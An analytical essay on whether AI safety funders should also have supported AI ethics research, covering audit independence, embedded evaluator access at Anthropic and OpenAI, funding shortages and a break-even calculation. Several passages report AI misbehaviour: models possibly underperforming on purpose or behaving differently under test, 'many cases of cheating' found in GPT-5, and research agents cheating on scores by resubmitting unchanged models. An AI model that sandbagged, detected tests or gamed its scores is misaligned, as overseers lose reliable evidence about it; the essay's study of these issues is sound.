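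A model might also hide what it can do. When METR examined GPT-5, it had an AI system check the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that such underperformance was unlikely, though the same review found many cases of cheating.

Regulators have dealt before with products that recognise a test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run cleanly when they detected an emissions test, and researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Comparing behaviour in tests and in use also works for AI, as long as the model can't detect that it is being monitored in use. Volkswagen's engineers had written the cheating software themselves, so investigators could find people who knew about it, but there may be no such people when a model behaves differently under test.

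Alignment research produced most of the tools for detecting deception by a model under test, such as reading its reasoning or examining its internal workings. AI ethics research had no equivalent because it had no reason to develop one in its early years. If a safety donor had cut funding for alignment research to pay for ethics audits, testing could have become worse overall, even with much better statistics.

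### Getting inside the company

Early auditors asked for little. In 2016 a group of academics who wanted to create fake profiles to test housing and job websites for discrimination sued the US government. They feared that breaking the sites' terms of use could be a crime under a computer hacking law. In 2020 a judge ruled that it would not be.

In autumn 2026, frontier developers offered far more than this, and no auditor of face-recognition software had ever had anything comparable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR staff would have employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff have company equipment and desks. They could see internal scores, training metrics and figures on computing power, and interview researchers, according to Mowshowitz's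 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four organisations, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and has rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has the assignment closest to Jacobs and Wallach's concerns, an audit of construct validity. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on the reward that the model is trained to earn.

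Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but sees the scheme as a retreat from Altman's promise.

Anthropic shared more evidence, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of what METR found most informative, to stop it from helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say where they rested on hidden evidence, and disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible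 that they had already crossed an early warning threshold, a judgement that readers outside the company can't check.

Buolamwini and Gebru, by contrast, could only send photographs and record the answers, but they could publish every number, and anyone with a similar set of photographs could repeat the work. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

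An evaluator's independence is harder to secure than its access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to decline the job. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially, but these criteria can't do much about friendships in a small field.

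Ethics researchers had thought about this in detail by 2022. *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and three co-authors, surveyed audits in finance, health and environmental regulation, and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to hold anyone accountable unless the institutions behind them are well designed. Economists had already shown how much the design matters in an experiment in Gujarat, India. Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned some factories an auditor at random and paid those auditors from a central fund, while other factories went on choosing and paying their own. The randomly assigned auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. New York's law on hiring software let employers choose their auditors, and both embedded schemes let developers choose theirs.

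More funding for this research would not obviously have given evaluators deeper access sooner. They had been asking for it for years, and the companies agreed within months of the Hugging Face intrusion. Before that, the companies had lacked a reason to agree, and another paper on audit design was unlikely to give them one. The funding might have improved the terms of access if METR had brought an expert on auditor independence to the negotiations.

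### Borrowing without paying

All of these papers were free to read, so a safety researcher who wanted to learn about construct validity could have downloaded Jacobs and Wallach, or read Cronbach and Meehl directly. The research had often not needed philanthropy either. Microsoft employed Wallach and, at the time of *Gender Shades*, Gebru.

Some researchers who test AI have drawn on ethics research. Bean and colleagues, a group that includes someone from Britain's AI Security Institute, took their definition of a benchmark from a 2021 paper by Raji and four others on the weaknesses of general-purpose tests. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), led by Stephen Casper with several co-authors from Apollo, was presented at FAccT, the main AI ethics conference. Apollo cites it in its 2026 case for embedded evaluators. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), by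 another group, applies two checks used by psychologists to 56 benchmarks.

But such borrowing is slow and patchy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 60% of safety papers never mention AI ethics and that most of the rest mention it only in passing. Researchers in both fields study badly specified benchmarks and unsuitable metrics, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when fields merely coexist, researchers in each tend to rediscover the other's tools without citing or learning from them. The existing collaboration between the fields depends on relatively few people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from their network of 4,564, the share of collaborations that crossed categories fell from about 17% to 9%.

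The delay can't have done much harm before 2023, because there were hardly any tests of dangerous capabilities to improve. After that, it may have led to two or three years of weaker tests. Arnold and Toner were still complaining about the state of measurement in August 2024, and the biology trial didn't start until the following summer. If the trial is a fair guide, the models of those years gave novices only modest help with laboratory work, so mistaken scores probably did limited damage, at least in biology, though they would do more now.

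A donor could have shortened the delay by paying experienced auditors to work alongside evaluators. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study had access to the written protocols on the internet, but nearly all failed to finish, because reading about a technique doesn't make someone able to do it. Auditing is probably similar, so evaluators would have learned more from working with those auditors than from reading their papers.

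A few measurement specialists would have been enough. Three of them working alongside a group like METR for two years, at $250,000 a year each, would have cost $1.5 million, less than half of one per cent of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. A donor could justify this small bridging grant by the improvement in tests alone. The donor could also have got most of the same benefit by hiring a psychologist, a clinical trialist and a forensic accountant who had never worked in AI ethics.

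## Whether technical alignment was short of money

A $1.5 million grant to ethics research would have barely set back alignment research, but moving a tenth of the budget might have set it back a lot, depending on whether alignment researchers were short of money. If they instead lacked experienced colleagues, or foundations lacked staff to review their proposals, some of the money moved to ethics research would otherwise have gone unspent.

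### Before 2021: a donor learning to spend

Money was probably a real limit in the safety field's first decade, when, according to Campos and Schiff, the field relied on modest gifts from a few private donors. Open Philanthropy's arrival changed that. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS that in the early years its team was mostly building the capacity to give away her and Dustin Moskovitz's money. Karnofsky also found in 2016 that senior staff time was scarcer than money. Spending a tenth of the AI budget on ethics research in 2017 would therefore have used mostly money that Open Philanthropy did not yet know how to spend.

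However, good alignment grants were scarce partly because there were so few alignment researchers, and early money can train more of them. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, gives an example in his 2025 letter. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative for a side project, a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. Its first cohort had five fellows. The project became MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

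Berger argues that many of the most important grantees did not look important at first. If Open Philanthropy had cut the weakest-looking tenth of its grants in 2019, it could easily have cut the students. But Berger was choosing from the successes, and many small grants from those years presumably led nowhere. The MATS grant was also less than 0.1% of what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI risk by 2023. A donor who took the money only from its biggest grants would probably not have lost a future MATS.

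### 2021 and 2022: FTX

By early 2022 alignment researchers had more places to ask for money than ever. The FTX Future Fund opened that February to give away part of Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. It hoped to give at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, to causes that included AI safety. A researcher whom Open Philanthropy turned down could now apply to another large donor, so moving a tenth of Open Philanthropy's budget would have done very little harm.

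FTX collapsed in November. The Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would be unable to honour many of its grants. Open Philanthropy's donors had lost heavily when technology shares fell that year, and it paused most new grants on long-term risks while it decided how selective to be. The Alignment Research Center, a technical group, said it would return a $1.25 million FTX grant, so it evidently had other money. Someone who had left a job because of a promised grant would have been in a much worse position.

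If Open Philanthropy had promised ethics groups a tenth of its AI budget that spring, the promise would have seemed to take almost nothing from alignment research. By December, keeping it would have meant deeper cuts to alignment when money was already short. Research grants often last for years, so how much they take from alignment depends on how much money is available later, as well as when the donor signs.

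### 2023 and 2024: short of grantmakers

After the collapse, some people were short of money. In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individual researchers and students, announced that it was unusually short of funds. In January 2024 AI Safety Camp, which trains new researchers, warned that its current session might be its last, but donors kept it going.

Open Philanthropy seems to have been shorter of staff than of money. In December 2024 the researcher Ozzie Gooen complained in the forum thread *Ozzie Gooen's Quick takes* that Open Philanthropy had given surprisingly little to technical AI safety in the last few years and had perhaps one full-time grantmaker for it. Peter Favaloro, who worked on those grants, replied on 4 December that a lack of grantmakers had indeed held back technical safety funding for a year or two, partly because Open Philanthropy had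 trouble hiring people with the right technical knowledge. But he added that when his team looked for what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised at "how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants it found.

If Favaloro was right, an extra $10 million for alignment in 2024 would have gone partly to mediocre work. Will Aldred had said in the same thread that hundreds of people were going through safety training programmes and then finding little money to work on anything. Both could be right, because a newly trained researcher with a promising idea and no supervisor is not ready for a grant, but might be after a year on a salary.

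Peter Wildeford, another participant, said people tended to assume that donors had already paid for every AI safety group worth funding. He thought this was mostly but not entirely accurate. Open Philanthropy couldn't fund some groups for reasons unrelated to how much good they did, and he didn't think any group should depend on one donor for its whole budget.

Open Philanthropy's money was also becoming less plentiful. According to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Good Ventures was approaching a rate of spending that would use up its founders' fortune in their lifetimes. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several smaller causes, which had made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. A new ethics programme that year would probably have displaced other spending, though not necessarily on alignment.

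Favaloro's team soon tested whether more good proposals existed. The *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, an open call for applications in early 2025, covered 21 research areas and initially required only 300 words. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million in five months, and substantially more if the applications were good enough. Its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding roughly doubled that year. The field was growing anyway, but the increase suggests that much of the fundable work had gone unfunded because nobody had the time to solicit proposals.

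### 2025 and 2026: money waiting for someone to spend it

By May 2026 the shortage of grantmakers had become severe. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimated that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that person, the money would usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving had closed one of its calls for proposals so that staff could look for founders for new organisations, who were also scarce. Muehlhauser was recruiting, so he had a reason to emphasise the shortage, but a foundation is unlikely to close a call for proposals unless it is short of staff time.

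One commenter, who had sometimes helped another donor choose grants, was puzzled by this and named five organisations, including Apollo and METR, that could each make good use of another $10 million. The commenter argued that if part-time advisers could identify these groups in a month or two, Coefficient Giving shouldn't have needed many more staff. Muehlhauser declined to discuss the five but explained why a good group might still have a gap in its budget. The group might be looking for other donors or waiting for Coefficient Giving to review its request, or its next project might be worthwhile but fall short of Coefficient Giving's standard.

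Coefficient Giving turns down some worthwhile projects because it expects to find better uses for the money later. Ethics grants in 2026 would therefore still take some money from alignment, but mostly from future years' budgets.

Those budgets may be very large. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Donating 10% of that each year would come to nearly $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation gives annually. Only part of it would go to AI safety. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) puts the likely gain for effective altruist causes of all kinds at tens of billions of dollars.

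Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stresses that the $40 billion is a projection that depends on both companies going public. It also ties the budgets of the people who investigate AI companies to those companies' share prices. In early 2022 safety researchers could reasonably have expected years of support from FTX, but by the end of the year they had none. A donor who gave up alignment grants in 2026 because they expected a windfall would take a similar risk.

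### Rejected applicants and closed organisations

It is odd that so many people couldn't get funding if money was plentiful. Another commenter on Muehlhauser's post complained angrily that safety organisations kept inviting people to apply for jobs and fellowships, rejected almost all of them, and then said they would love to take everyone eligible but lacked the funding. The commenter suspected that the organisations enjoyed having very low acceptance rates.

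A shortage of grantmakers could produce the same experience. MATS admits 4–7% of its applicants. The head of a programme like that has a fixed budget until a grantmaker finds time to consider a bigger one, so they can truthfully tell applicants that money is short even when the donor has too much of it. Extra money alone might not help many applicants, since trainees need experienced researchers to supervise them. A rejected applicant usually can't tell whether the donor lacked money, time or enthusiasm.

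The best-known closures aren't good evidence that alignment research was short of money. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024 after years of conflict with its faculty at Oxford, which had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020. The Center for AI Policy ran out of money in 2025, but it lobbied Congress and did no technical research. The Long-Term Future Fund's shortage in 2023 is better evidence, because its small grants helped people enter alignment research. Cutting those people's funding would have done more damage than cutting an established laboratory's by the same amount.

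### Whether AI could redo the lost work

Any loss of alignment research to ethics grants in 2018 would matter less if AI could now do the same research cheaply.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten alignment failures, including deception, social bias and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it on a small open model for about half an hour and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

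Twenty-eight safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, proposed methods for seven of the same failures. They had up to eight hours each and earned $150 an hour. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent costs about $4 an hour, so the longest run by a team of five costs $960, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, though the computing for training is extra. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

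In another test, a single agent trained an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model than the others. After 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The agent was trying to raise the model's score on that audit, so the result probably overstates how much the model improved in general.

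Agents can therefore redo much of the routine work that a cut might have lost, but they rely on earlier research. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29.4% when they had the review, though this compares only one run with another. On jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, the agents combined ordinary safety training with a technique that Andy Arditi and colleagues published in 2024 and that Arditi had worked on at MATS. If Open Philanthropy had turned the Stanford students down in 2019, the agents might have had less research to use in 2026.

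The agents also need a score they can try to raise. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public benchmarks, and they warn that their results may not apply to open-ended research, such as finding ways to supervise a model whose work people can't check. Agents couldn't work this way on a danger that nobody has learned to measure, and failures that appear only after a model has worked for days would be slow and expensive to test. Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 2.4% involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

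Without a score, somebody has to judge which ideas deserve the effort, and AI models are still poor at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between safety research proposals in 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong preferences. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, or about 55, compared with an estimated 77% for another human expert. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well as the model about one time in 25.

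*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness by comparing AI-generated research proposals with papers that people later wrote. In a blind comparison, experts judged the proposals that resembled no human paper to be less feasible and less likely to succeed than the human papers that resembled no proposal. This makes it less likely that those proposals were simply good ideas that people had overlooked.

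Chen and colleagues found that giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference, but their agents could quickly find out whether an idea worked. An alignment researcher in 2018 who was trying to work out what could go wrong with systems that did not yet exist had no such quick test, so human judgement may still matter for that kind of work.

Automation also strengthens the case for funding ethics research on construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Agents will improve whatever a benchmark measures, even if it is the wrong thing. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, methods that the agents developed against a single benchmark didn't generalise. Fixing a bad benchmark in 2018 would have helped a few researchers, but doing so now could improve the work of thousands of agents.

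### A break-even sum

A simple calculation can show how these considerations trade off when the money for ethics research comes out of the alignment budget. The values are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them.

Loss = *s* × *e* × *A*

Gain = *p* × *q* × *r* + *v* − *c*

Both results are in percentage points of catastrophic risk, so a gain of 1 would mean the chance of a catastrophe fell from, say, 10% to 9%. The last column gives the value at which the loss and gain would be equal if nothing else changed.

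| Input | Meaning | Starting value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | Share of alignment funding moved | 10% | 3.3% |
| *e* | Percentage fall in alignment's benefit for each 1% cut | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| *A* | Risk reduction that alignment funding achieves | 2 points | 0.67 points |
| *p* | Chance that the grants create an alliance | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| *q* | Chance that the alliance changes the law | 0.1 | 0.3 |
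| *r* | Risk reduction from the changed law | 1 point | 3 points |
| *v* | Risk reduction from better evaluations | 0 | 0.04 points |
| *c* | Added risk from political damage | 0 | none |

With the starting values, a 10% cut removes 3% of alignment's 2-point benefit, or 0.06 points. The gain is 0.2 × 0.1 × 1, or 0.02 points. Joint funding therefore does three times as much harm as good. No value of *c* can offset this, because political damage only adds to the harm.

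Changing any other input can reverse the answer, but most would have to change by a factor of three. Smaller changes can also reverse it when combined. If *e* and *q* were both 0.2, the loss and the gain would be equal, at 0.04 points each.

The funding history matters mainly for estimating *e*. If *e* were the same at every level of funding, doubling the budget would raise alignment's benefit by about 23% at a value of 0.3 and about 7% at 0.1. The lower value is believable for the spring of 2022, when researchers had two large donors to choose from, and for 2026, when money was available but there were too few grantmakers to distribute it. It is much less believable for 2023, when the Long-Term Future Fund was running short of money. For the years before 2021, it depends on which funding would have been cut. Trimming the biggest grants might have done very little harm, while losing MATS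 could have done more harm than all the other cuts together.

Automated research would reduce the loss further. If AI could now recover two-thirds of what was lost to a past funding cut, the loss would fall from 0.06 points to 0.02 and match the gain. Chen and colleagues' results make that plausible for a grant that paid for engineering, but not for one that would have led to a new way of thinking about the problem.

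People disagree most about *A*. Gooen guessed that effective altruists' whole effort on AI safety, including policy work as well as alignment, might be reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe over 20 years from 20% to 15%, or by 5 percentage points. If *A* is 5, the loss rises to 0.15 points, and *e* would have to be as low as 0.04 for the two sides to balance. Someone who thinks alignment research mostly helps companies sell more capable models might set *A* at zero, in which case moving the money would lose nothing.

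On the other hand, *p* should include only alliances that would not have formed anyway. The New Orleans meeting brought many of the same groups together without a decade of research grants, which is a reason to set *p* below 0.2. The calculation also treats law and alignment as separate. A law requiring developers to make their models safe would achieve more if somebody knew how to do it, so a cut to alignment funding might reduce *r* as well.

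The small bridging grant from the discussion of evaluations looks good by this calculation. Moving $1.5 million out of 2025's safety budget would make *s* about 0.4%, so the loss would be less than 0.003 percentage points. Three measurement specialists wouldn't create an alliance, but they would offset that loss if they improved evaluations enough to lower the risk by about one chance in 40,000.

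### When the money is new

If the donors had paid for ethics research with money that would never have gone to alignment, both *s* and the loss would be zero. Joint funding would then lower the risk if *p* × *q* × *r* + *v* exceeded *c*. With the starting values, the grants have a 2% chance of producing a law worth 1 point. If they also had a 2% chance of instead making safety partisan enough to lose a law of the same value, the expected harm would cancel the benefit.

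Even new money would take up grantmakers' time, though. If one of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers had spent 2026 on ethics research, between $30 million and $100 million of safety grants would have had to wait, by Muehlhauser's estimate. That is 3% to 10% of the roughly $1 billion he expected Coefficient Giving to commit to AI that year, and the delay could have hurt alignment almost as much as a cut of the same size. Even at 3%, the loss in the illustrative calculation would be 0.018 points, nearly as large as the gain.

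A safety donor could give the money to a foundation that already funds ethics research, which would take almost no staff time. But the donor would then meet few of the researchers it funded, and they might never think of it as an ally.
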